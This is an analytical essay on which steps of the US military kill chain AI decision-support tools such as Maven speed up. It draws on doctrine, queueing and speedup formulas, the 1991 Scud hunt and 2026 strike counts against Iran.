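# Which steps of the military kill chain AI speeds up, and which it does not

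## The six steps of the kill chain and the checks inside them

A kill chain is the sequence of steps an armed force takes from first noticing something to striking it and checking the result. The US version has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which officers shorten to F2T2EA, and is used mainly for targets that appear during an operation. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been adding artificial intelligence to parts of this sequence, and senior officers say it saves a great deal of time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East during the 2026 war with Iran. Cooper wrote that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours, sometimes days, to seconds, while people still decide what to shoot. His claim is about processes within the chain, and how much of the chain it covers depends on the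 work each step involves, which differs greatly from step to step.

The kill chain began with a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff. In October 1996 he said that by 2025 or so an air force would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the ground or at sea, anywhere in the world. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The practical problem behind the chain was how to hit mobile missile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), American pilots hit fixed targets with great success but could not catch Iraq's Scud launchers, whose crews fired and drove off before aircraft could locate them.

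A figure for the length of a kill chain means little unless the reader knows where it starts and stops. In February 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, set a lasting goal of "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan a place to bombs on the target. *From Sensor to Shooter*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead measures Jumper's ten minutes or less from when a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it, which leaves out tasking the sensor and the weapon's flight.

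### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a truck carrying a ballistic missile has been hidden under trees, and its crew now drives it into the open to fire.

In the *find* step, forces detect something that might be a target. For example, a drone's radar picks up a large vehicle on a road that was empty an hour ago. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, tells commanders to point sensors where earlier analysis suggests that targets will appear, rather than send them on unfocused searches. At this point the vehicle is only a candidate, and it may be a fuel tanker. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) allow for several outcomes, including looking again, handing the object to slower planning, discarding it, and adding it to the list of things that forces must not strike.

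The *fix* step establishes what the vehicle is and exactly where it is. Operators turn more sensors on it, and analysts compare the radar return with other evidence, such as video or an intercepted radio signal. This should produce a positive identification (PID), a location accurate enough to shoot at, and an estimate of how long the launcher will remain vulnerable, which sets the deadline for everyone else. A PID is the judgment, to a required level of certainty, that the object is a lawful military target.

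To *track* the launcher is to keep watching it. If it goes under a bridge and the operators lose it, they probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for tracking to continue through the later steps until somebody has determined the effect of the strike, so a slow decision also keeps a sensor occupied.

In the *target* step, which includes most of the human work in the chain, people decide whether to attack the launcher, choose the means and obtain approval.

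To *engage* is to send the order to an aircraft, ship or battery, confirm once more that the target is hostile, and carry out the attack. The crew has to receive and understand the order, and then the weapon has to reach the target.

To *assess* is to find out whether the weapon hit, and whether it wrecked the launcher or only the road beside it. The first look is seldom conclusive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that staffs generally do not recommend a second attack based on it, although commanders may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

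Real operations often depart from this order. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix the launcher almost at once, and may then attack without lengthy coordination. Controllers can use a satellite link to give the Tomahawk Block IV missile, in service since 2004, a new target in flight, so some of the targeting can come after the launch.

Mike Benitez, an Air Force weapons officer, thought such cases were reason enough to replace the model. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) proposed dropping "track" and "target". Aircrews use "target" for assigning sensors to an object, while headquarters use it for choosing and approving an attack. Benitez also held that approval is an outside variable and not a step in the process, because it varies with the rules in force and with who holds the authority. His complaint about the word "target" is fair, but if approval were left out, someone could report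 a fast chain even when the strike was slow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count approval as a product of the target step, which is the better convention for working out where the time goes.

### What happens inside "target"

The U.S. Air Force concedes that this step can be the longest of the six because it must satisfy so many requirements. For a strike from the air, the air operations center, the headquarters that plans and runs the air campaign, handles most of the work.

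Positive identification (PID) is the foundation, although strictly speaking it should already be done in the fix step. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, which adds an "exploit" step to the chain, includes a reservation by Italy specifying that in dynamic targeting PID belongs to "fix". In practice, identification continues after that step. Analysts and sensor operators refine it while they track, the staff cannot validate a target without it, and somebody confirms it again before the weapon is fired. Knowing that the vehicle is a launcher is also not enough. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whose side the object is on, what type it is and, where possible, what its operators intend to do.

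Operations staff then validate the target. They ask whether destroying this launcher serves the commander's objectives and whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces in a given operation may use force. They also check the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and the restricted target list, which covers lawful targets that may be struck only under certain conditions, for instance not in daylight. A launcher parked beside a hospital does not gain the hospital's protection, but it does require special handling and possibly a more senior approver.

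Targeteers, the specialists who analyse targets and prepare the material for attacking them, then measure the precise coordinates of the point the weapon should hit. A satellite-guided bomb flies to its coordinates whether or not the launcher is still there, so the measurement has to be accurate and recent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force officials were already admitting in 2003 that this processing could take too long for a fleeting target.

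Choosing the weapon is the separate job of the weaponeer, whom Smith describes in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* as the person who matches weapons and fuses to targets. Weaponeers use tests, models and combat experience to estimate the average result of many hypothetical attacks, but this average cannot predict how any one bomb will perform. Meanwhile, other staff look for an aircraft or battery that is close enough, has the fuel and the right munitions, can survive the local defences and will not cross the path of friendly forces.

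Once targeteers have a weapon and an aimpoint, they can carry out a collateral damage estimation (CDE), the set procedure for estimating civilian harm from that combination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) builds the method around five basic questions. The more demanding estimates need expertise that the headquarters may not have on site, so a strike may depend on people on another continent. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded the 2011 air campaign over Libya, reported that the Air Force Targeting Center, a support organisation outside the theatre, supplied about three quarters of the campaign's collateral damage work and 90 percent of its weapon solutions.

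The estimate applies only to the case the staff analysed. The U.S. Air Force warns that small changes in targeting can have an outsized effect on such figures, so a different bomb, or a launcher that has moved one street over, may require a new estimate. Even with an estimate, planners and commanders must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, in which case the law of war forbids the attack.

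Military lawyers, whom US forces call judge advocates, help with that judgment. They review targets against the law and the rules of engagement, and the US Air Force wants them constantly available throughout planning. Their role is advisory, so if a lawyer objects to striking the launcher, the decision still rests with the commanders and operators.

Engagement authority, the right to approve a particular strike, can be held at very different levels of command. The commander of the whole joint force may delegate it to the air commander, who may pass it down to the director of the operations center or the chief of its operations division. For certain sensitive targets, it stays above the joint force commander. A strike from the same launcher could therefore need approval from an officer in the room or from officials in a national capital, which is one reason approval delays vary so much.

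Much of this work can overlap. While analysts are still working out what the vehicle is, a targeteer can check the no-strike list, a lawyer can read the applicable rules and the operations staff can find out which aircraft are nearby. For this reason, both the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs recommend running target actions alongside the earlier steps. But a short sequence of tasks must happen in order, however many people or computers are available. A final damage estimate needs a weapon and an aimpoint, and an approver needs the identification and the estimate.

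The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that staffs who rush this sequence give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack. They may also divert an aircraft whose bombs do not suit the job, or send a crew in without the usual jamming and escort.

### Two clocks: deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher falls under dynamic targeting because it became a target too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff knew, developed and approved in advance. The U.S. Air Force says the two differ in the timing of the steps, not in their substance. That is true, but the difference in timing is very large.

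Deliberate air strikes follow the air tasking order, a daily document that assigns aircraft to targets for a 24-hour period. Staffs usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing each order, and about five are in progress at any time: one being carried out, one being assessed and three at successive stages of preparation. Each order also draws on much longer planning. Smith writes that planning for NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo and Serbia began ten months before the first strike, with an initial plan of 250 targets. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners had 4,000 potential targets by 2002, and targeteers compiled a no-strike list of more than 1,000 facilities.

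The U.S. Air Force attributes the cycle's three-day length to time and distance, since crews and aircraft have to be ready and in place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are less sure that it has to take so long. They think AI could greatly shorten the cycle, and that the main obstacle is information that individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Both views can be right about different parts of the 72 hours, since better software could save planners the work of collecting spreadsheets but would not reduce the distance between airfields and targets.

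Dynamic targeting may have to be finished in minutes. The U.S. Air Force warns against the mistake of equating it with moving targets and deliberate targeting with fixed ones. Deliberate targeting can include putting an aircraft on call for a launcher that planners expect to appear, and dynamic targeting can include a building under observation that becomes a target only when a particular person walks in.

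Fast strikes also depend heavily on slow planning. If the launcher is destroyed within minutes of leaving the trees, the commander had probably already declared launchers a priority, written the rules for attacking them and kept armed aircraft nearby. The biggest difference between the launcher and a planned target is in approval. The commander approves the mission against a planned target and passes engagement authority to the crew before take-off, so nobody waits for permission in the air, whereas somebody has to approve the attack on the launcher while the truck is moving. When many targets are hit on the first day of a war, people may therefore have made most of the decisions to attack them weeks earlier.

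### Where the software sits

In the kill chain, a decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the wider class of decision-support systems by six functions: they take in data of all kinds, generate information suited to each user's role, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, give all users a common body of knowledge, and connect to older systems so that users don't have to retype data.

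The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. The wider programme includes the image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform where users see what those models detect, along with much else. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a count of 179 data sources feeding the version that US Central Command used in 2024.

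For the launcher, the process would work roughly like this. A model picks out the vehicle in drone video and draws a yellow box around it on a map-based screen. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. A user selects the target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike it, listing each one's time to strike, distance and fuel needs. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in plain English. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staffs previously did this work across eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

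Every US combatant command had licences for Maven by early 2026, and in March of that year Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a permanent line in the Pentagon's budget. Maven has functions in the find, fix, target, engage and assess steps, but it covers them unevenly. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities from Palantir's documentation, including computer-vision detection, target management and the planning of deliberate strikes. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include collateral damage estimation or legal review.

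## Time per target, targets per day and the slowest step

Software that speeds up some steps of the kill chain can let a force process a single target sooner, handle more targets in a day, or do the same work with fewer people. Latency is the time one target takes to pass through a step or the whole chain. Throughput is the number of targets the process handles in an hour or a day. Officials and reporters often call all three gains "speed", but a force can achieve any one of them without the others.

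Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. These warnings make flying safer, but they do not by themselves increase the number of strikes per day.

A force can prepare more targets per day without preparing each one faster. A headquarters that adds a second planning team will prepare about twice as many targets, but each will take as long as before. Deliberate targeting works in a similar way because its air tasking orders overlap. Each order takes days to prepare, but staffs finish one every day, so a force can still strike hundreds of targets daily.

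Retired General Joseph Votel, who ran US Central Command between 2016 and 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. CSIS reports that in later Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000. That saves many staff, but a cell that only matches the older one's performance is no faster.

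A force sometimes has to strike fewer targets per day in order to strike each one sooner. In *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, a study for Australia's defence research agency, Hew (2017) described the usual approach to dynamic targets as "just-in-case", with aircraft and guns waiting on standby in case a target appears. An aircraft circling near a suspected launcher can attack it within minutes, but it strikes nothing while it circles. The 24-hour planning cycle uses aircraft more efficiently but works only against targets that move slowly. Hew thought faster communications might reduce this trade-off by letting commanders connect a sensor to a weapon when they needed to.

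### What one faster step does for the whole chain

Suppose the steps run one after another. Let *p* be the share of the total time that goes into one step, and let *s* be the number of times faster that software makes it. The other steps still take 1 − *p* of the original time, while the accelerated step now takes *p*/*s*. The whole chain therefore speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

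Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole program.

In a hypothetical kill chain that lasts 60 minutes, exploitation, the work of turning raw sensor data such as video or intercepts into a statement about what is where, takes 30. If software makes exploitation ten times faster, it takes 3 minutes and the whole chain takes 33. In the formula, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 10, so S is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Making exploitation a thousand times faster would cut the chain to 30 minutes and two seconds, but speeding up exploitation alone can't bring it below 30 minutes because the other steps still take that long.

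In the same example, with exploitation down to 3 minutes, making it another ten times faster would save less than 3 more minutes, while cutting the other steps by a third would save 10. Once *s* is large, its exact size has little effect on S. Conley's figures imply that AI made his process between 400 and 900 times faster, and in that range S is almost exactly 1/(1 − *p*). Readers therefore need *p*, the share of the chain's time that the process used to take, to judge how much such a gain speeds up the whole chain, but officials who announce these gains rarely give it.

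The formula can overstate or understate the time saved by speeding up a step. It assumes that steps don't overlap, but targeting staffs do a lot of their work in parallel. If the 30 minutes of exploitation ran alongside a 25-minute search for a suitable aircraft, making exploitation ten times faster would save only 5 minutes, because the search would still take 25. The formula also leaves out the extra work that delays can cause. When a launcher drives off, staffs have to find and fix it again, and faster exploitation may avoid some of this repeated work.

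### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

The formula describes one target moving through the chain alone. When many arrive together, they also have to wait for each other. The basic rule for queues is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. The law holds for almost any queue, as long as items leave about as fast as they arrive over the long run. Headquarters starts one air tasking order a day, and each takes about five days from first preparation to assessment, so the law gives about five orders in progress at any time.

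If ten people review possible targets and spend 12 minutes on each, each person gets through five an hour and the group handles 50. If new detection software then sends them 200 an hour, the force would need 40 reviewers working at once to keep giving each target 12 minutes. With only ten, either the backlog grows by 150 targets an hour or each review shrinks to 3 minutes, which leaves less time to catch a mistake.

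After eight hours, 1,200 targets are waiting. The team still clears 50 an hour, so a target that joins the end of the line will wait a full day for review. Before the new software, it might have had an answer in 12 minutes. Faster detection has therefore made this target's latency much worse. Real staffs would rank the waiting targets and discard most of them instead of reviewing them in order. The software might still help by giving them a better 50 to choose from, but a count of targets handled would not show this.

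Queues also form well before the average arrival rate reaches the limit, because targets arrive in bunches. In *An Analysis of the Open Architecture Warfare System Domain Model*, Marshall, LeMay and colleagues (2007) simulated a US Navy cruiser facing a surprise assault by a group of small watercraft and a mass attack by about fifty craft of various sizes. The surprise assault mainly tests latency, because the crew has little time to react to the first boat. In the mass attack, a crew that deals quickly with each craft can still fall behind. The researchers looked for bottlenecks in both scenarios and concluded that the Navy's design had overlooked the people who had to make the decisions.

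### A simulation of the Air Force's own queues

The US Air Force was studying such queues long before Maven. From 2002 it paid the contractor SRA International to model how an air operations center handles dynamic targets, including especially urgent ones, called time-sensitive targets. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) describes how the firm's analysts read Air Force procedures, interviewed veterans of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and visited headquarters in Korea, South Carolina and Nevada. They then modeled the process in Extend, a simulation program originally used to model factories.

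In the model, sensors collect imagery and a network carries it to an exploitation center. Analysts there send possible targets to the operations center, where a candidate that passes review becomes a nomination and moves from desk to desk. Intercepted signals, reports from special forces and other intelligence come in separately. For each desk, the program records how long a task waits, how long somebody works on it and how busy that person is. Separating waiting time from working time is useful because a better tool shortens the work at a desk but may do little for a task that is waiting behind ten others.

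In one sample run of the model, a target took between 8.12 and 29.40 minutes, with an average of 19.56. This is the time from the target's nomination until the center releases the orders, so it covers planning the attack and getting approval. It excludes the search, the exploitation before the nomination, and the weapon's flight. General Jumper's goal of single-digit minutes included all of those steps, yet in the model planning and approval alone took about twice that long on average.

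These figures are all model outputs, not measurements from combat. When the paper came out, SRA had only recently received logs from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had not yet put them into the model. SRA checked the model mainly by briefing its Air Force customers, asking for their comments and using the model in practice. The results are informed estimates of how the process behaved, so the second decimal place means very little.

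SRA also used the model to predict what four new technologies would do in a 2004 Air Force experiment. It ran the existing process and a version with the new technology on the same inputs, then compared the results.

| Technology | Purpose | Predicted gain alone | Predicted gain with NCCT and GRIDLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCT | Lets sensors on different platforms cue each other automatically | 18.2–83.3% | – |
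| GRIDLOCK | Matches new images to a reference database, so that a user can click on a point to get precise coordinates | 19–69% | – |
| SIRS | Detects and locates jamming of satellite communications | 52% | 65.4–77.8% |
| Suter III | Combines intelligence and operations against terrorist networks, sometimes without using a bomb | 7–26% | 39–51% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since Newman and colleagues describe some of these gains as shorter timelines and others as improvements on existing capability. NCCT's range is wide because the result depended heavily on the scenario. The gains also overlap. SIRS alone was expected to save 52 percent, and adding two more technologies raised that to at most 77.8 percent.

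The paper credits GRIDLOCK with a fourfold increase in throughput for the targets it suits, which are points on the ground that a force attacks with weapons such as satellite-guided bombs. Even if the 69 percent in the table is a cut in time, it would make the process only about 3.2 times faster, so the fourfold figure must measure something else. A likely explanation is that measuring coordinates, which the paper calls slow and laborious, was the step that limited throughput, and speeding it up would have let through the targets waiting for it.

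Suter III also saved time because it could act on an enemy by means other than a physical strike, so staff could often skip the detailed positive identification and collateral damage estimate. It did not make these checks any faster for staff who were planning to drop a bomb.

Newman and colleagues warn that a new system can work very well and still bring no overall gain, or can improve one part of the process at another's expense. They call this "moving the bottleneck". For example, if GRIDLOCK quadruples the supply of targets with good coordinates, whoever approves the attacks may have four times as much to read. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer makes a similar point about the AI of 2026, saying that forces that see farther and hit faster give their own organisations much more information to process.

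The process that SRA modelled also handled only a small part of the targeting in the 2003 Iraq campaign. The campaign included 156 time-sensitive missions and 686 dynamic ones, while commanders and staffs nominated some 30,000 targets. The comparison is rough because missions and nominations are different units, but even an instant dynamic process would have made little difference to the number of targets the coalition hit.

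### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The best-known figure from the 2026 war with Iran measures throughput. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long each target took, which could have been minutes or years. President Trump gave the final order for the whole plan more than nine and a half hours before the first strikes. Over the first two days, B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips from the United States, so planners had probably picked the bombers' targets many hours before the bombs fell.

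Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that US forces, with the help of AI, had sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the statement was authentic. In a 4 March briefing that Iran Watch also transcribed, Caine gave almost the same number, over 2,000 targets after about 100 hours, as the total for the entire US campaign. Stanley was therefore crediting AI with a part in practically every strike, though he did not specify how large a part.

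Observers disagree about how much of this tempo is due to AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it "unachievable by humans alone". CSIS describes the opening day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but does not name the earlier campaign it is comparing with. Even Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the 4 March briefing only that the air power was twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Air power is a vague unit, so this does not refute the tenfold claim. But staffs in 2003 managed the 30,000 nominations, more than 700 a day over about six weeks, with the software of the time. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, has covered Maven's use against Iran in detail, but says of the thousand targets that this "doesn't have to be because of AI" (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven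 and the Age of AI Warfare*).

The rate also fell sharply after the first day. Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, reported the count from Central Command (CENTCOM) after three days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) give later totals. Dividing the differences between these counts by the number of days between them gives approximate daily rates.

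| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | Iran Watch |
| 72 hours | over 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| About 100 hours | over 2,000 | 250 | Iran Watch |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 450 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 220 | The Washington Institute |

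The last row is the least certain, because *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the 13,000 total about a week earlier. With the later date, the average for the whole period was about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate.

The software presumably did not get slower after the first day, so something else must have determined the rate of strikes. The opening attack used missiles and more than 100 aircraft that had been waiting, and those aircraft then had to return, refuel and rearm. The rate rose again in the second week. On 4 March, Caine had announced a shift from large planned attacks with long-range missiles to bombing from directly overhead, and Hegseth had said that more bombers and fighters were arriving. Both attributed the heavier strikes they expected to aircraft, munitions and control of the air. The timing fits their account, although the choice of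 targets, or a shortage of good ones, could also have changed the rate.

Maven seems to have had capacity to spare. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. It is unclear how much work "process" covers. But if the figure is even roughly right, the software could handle more than ten times as many targets as US forces struck on an average day, so it was not what limited the number of strikes. CSIS, citing an official in Manson's book, reports that language models brought a fivefold increase in targeting "speed". This may be the same claim, since going from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day is also a fivefold increase, but a higher daily total does not mean that any one target is processed in a fifth of the time.

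A high target count does not guarantee success either. O'Connor writes that by late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### How many targets were already on a list

If planners had already prepared most of the opening day's targets, fast targeting explains less of the day's total than it seems to. Caine's remarks give some support for this. He called the attack the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against "this particular target set", and said that air strikes and long-range weapons had neutralised "hundreds of pre-planned targets". He did not say how many of the other targets were new.

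Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that such targets come from a Central Command list, which the United States has built up over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that AI at present mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. For fixed sites on the list, most of the slow work had happened before the war.

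The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* seems to report the opposite, that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts can both be true, because a system that moves certain sites to the top of an existing list has "suggested" them, even if an analyst entered them years ago. Georgia Tech similarly describes Claude as helping planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. The evidence supports the claim that hundreds of targets on or soon after the first day, and probably a majority, came from an existing list, but it does not establish an exact share.

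Preparing targets in advance also reduces the number of staff needed. If each of 1,000 targets takes ten hours of work, a force would need more than 400 people working without a break to finish within the opening 24 hours, but only about fourteen working eight-hour days over three months. The opening-day total is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers were rushed. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, which even the ten imaginary reviewers could handle at 12 minutes each. Finding out what happened would require knowing how long real staff spent on each decision, and Manson notes that this would take far more transparency from the military.

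### Which processes went from days to seconds

In a video on 11 March, Admiral Cooper said AI can turn hours "and sometimes even days into seconds". His claim is about latency, but he did not specify the process, the software or the step of the kill chain. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him saying shortly before this that AI systems help his command sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can make decisions faster.

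He probably meant searching, sorting and summarising information. This fits his remarks in April, when he again talked about teams using AI to sift through information, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). His command's spokesman, whom Jewish World Review quotes, said that AI narrows down what analysts need to look at and produces "points of interest", which matches the find step and the start of fix. Albergotti claims somewhat more broadly that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, so part of the target step may also have become faster.

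None of this covers the whole chain, which cannot be completed in seconds if a bomber has to cross an ocean. If the process Cooper had in mind used to take four hours of a sixteen-hour chain, and now takes four seconds, the other steps would still take twelve hours.

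## Getting a sensor onto the target

Software can sift data in seconds, but only after a sensor has collected it. For a fixed site that has been on a list for decades, that happened long before the war. For a launcher that has just driven out from under the trees, staff must decide where to look, get a drone, aircraft or satellite into position, and then keep it in view. These delays occur in the find, fix and track steps. Most come from distance, weather and a shortage of aircraft, so faster computers reduce them only indirectly.

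### The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers

Iraq's Scud launchers were hard to find in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, Soviet crews needed up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than half an hour. They also hid launchers in gullies and under highway bridges, set out realistic decoys, and avoided transmissions that might reveal a missile before launch. *Time-Critical Targeting* (Marzolf 2004) reports that a crew could leave the site within five minutes of firing.

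Often the first sign of a launcher was the launch itself, which American warning satellites could detect. From then on the area to search grew quickly. The Pentagon reckoned that a launcher could move five miles in ten minutes, which could leave an aircraft 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. That is the area of a circle with a five-mile radius. In general, if the launcher drives at speed *v* and the searcher arrives *t* minutes after it left, the area is

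A = π(vt)²

Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area to be searched. At the Pentagon's figure of half a mile a minute, a 20-minute delay leaves 314 square miles to search and a 50-minute delay leaves nearly 2,000. The actual area was smaller because launchers had to follow passable ground, but a launcher that has reached its hiding place is also much harder to see.

In 1991, British and American special forces searched parts of western Iraq, a region of about 29,000 square miles, for mobile missile launchers. One method was to watch for the fireball of a launch and work out from the roads where the launcher would go next. When a British team found a target, its message went to the air control centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to a strike aircraft. Bombs arrived 50 minutes or more after the team had identified the target.

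Commanders had also tried to remove the flight time by keeping F-15E and F-16 aircraft circling over the areas where they expected launches. This mostly failed because the crews had trouble identifying launchers. According to the RAND study, they saw a mobile launcher on 42 occasions but could pick it out well enough to release a weapon only eight times. On their infrared and radar displays, a launcher looked almost the same as a truck. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a footnoted comparison published in May 2026 by the pseudonymous essayist secretaryrofdefenserock, says that the crews saw 42 launches, not 42 launchers. A pilot can see a missile rise without seeing the vehicle it came from. The difficulty of finding launchers had already shown up in a prewar flight test, in which the same types of aircraft had less than a 50 percent chance of finding one even when their crews had its exact coordinates.

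The hunt took up a large part of the air campaign. Marzolf counts more than 4,700 sorties, while secretaryrofdefenserock counts about 1,500 strikes and another 1,000 planned patrols that attacked other targets instead. The hunt also took nearly a fifth of all F-15E sorties. The official postwar survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iraq's rate of fire fell from 4.7 missiles a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war, though it rose again near the end. The survey attributed the decline to disruption rather than a loss of launchers, since crews under threat from the air had to move more cautiously.

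### What changed when aircraft could stay and watch

The crews of the fighters circling in 1991 were close enough to strike but could not identify what they saw. The Predator drone, which the US Air Force armed with Hellfire missiles in 2001, could loiter for many hours, provide video clear enough to identify a vehicle, and attack. These abilities had previously been split among different aircraft.

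If a launch is detected but a sensor arrives 20 minutes after the launcher has left, the search area is 314 square miles. Software that saves five minutes of processing would cut it to 177 square miles, which is much smaller but still has to be searched. If a drone was already watching the launcher, no search is needed, and its crew can follow the vehicle to its hiding place and wait. Major General Daniel Leaf, who was in charge of the Air Force's operational requirements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2003 that such a drone can "park overhead and stare" until the target comes out again. He also pointed out that no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain if the nearest strike aircraft is 20 minutes away.

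In Afghanistan, the Air Force sent live Predator video straight to the crews of AC-130 gunships, who could open fire on arrival instead of first making a couple of passes to get their bearings. Faster communication helped here too, but only because a drone was already over the target.

The weakness of this method is that it takes many aircraft. By Marzolf's figures, a Predator cruised at 70 to 90 knots. It could cover about 15 miles in ten minutes, so one drone could reach any point in an area of roughly 700 square miles in that time. Keeping all of western Iraq within ten minutes of a Predator would have taken at least 40 in the air at once, with more on the ground to relieve them. The proposed 2003 budget would have paid for 22. The Reaper, the Predator's successor, flies more than twice as fast, which would cut the number needed to less than a quarter. But Iran is more than twenty times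 the size of the area in western Iraq, and a drone ten minutes away from a target is not necessarily watching it.

Drones also have to survive over the target. The Predator usually loitered at 15,000 feet or lower to get clear video, which put it within reach of anti-aircraft guns. By 2004 the Air Force had lost more than 19 Predators. Persistent surveillance worked best against people and vehicles in places where nobody could effectively fire on the aircraft.

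### Waiting for a satellite

A satellite can photograph defended territory, but it has to fly low to capture detail, and a low satellite cannot stay over one place. Marzolf says most imaging satellites orbit 60 to 600 miles up, and reports that officials were concerned that satellites in low and medium orbits could watch a target for only a few tens of minutes at a time. The time between useful passes is called the revisit time.

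If a launcher is in the open for *d* minutes, and passes come at regular intervals of *R* minutes, the chance that at least one pass falls within that period is roughly

P = d/R

as long as *d* is shorter than *R*. A launcher that needs 30 minutes in the open has a 25 percent chance of being overflown if the revisit time is two hours, and a 50 percent chance if it is one hour. Only a revisit time of 30 minutes or less makes a pass certain. More satellites therefore help a great deal. Software that reads the resulting picture instantly leaves P where it was.

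A satellite can miss a target even when it passes overhead. Orbits are predictable, so a careful crew can stay under cover until a known satellite has passed. Clouds block ordinary cameras, and according to weather records that Marzolf cites, poor weather is a factor about half the time in three of the four main regions where US forces expected to fight. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, but their pictures are often too coarse to show exactly what a vehicle is. Satellites that intercept radio and radar signals can cover the same area continuously from a much higher orbit, but they detect an enemy only when it transmits.

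A single satellite pass also gives only a snapshot. It may find the launcher and even fix its position, but another sensor has to track it once the satellite is over the horizon.

### Who gets the drone

Sensors are scarce, so a force needs a procedure for sharing them. It usually begins with a question, such as whether launchers are using a particular tunnel. An analyst works out which kind of sensor could provide the answer and submits a request. Collection managers, the officers who allocate sensors, check that the request is valid, see whether it conflicts or overlaps with others, and rank it. The collection manager for the joint force then merges the needs of the air, land and sea commanders into one ranked list and assigns aircraft and satellites to the tasks on it.

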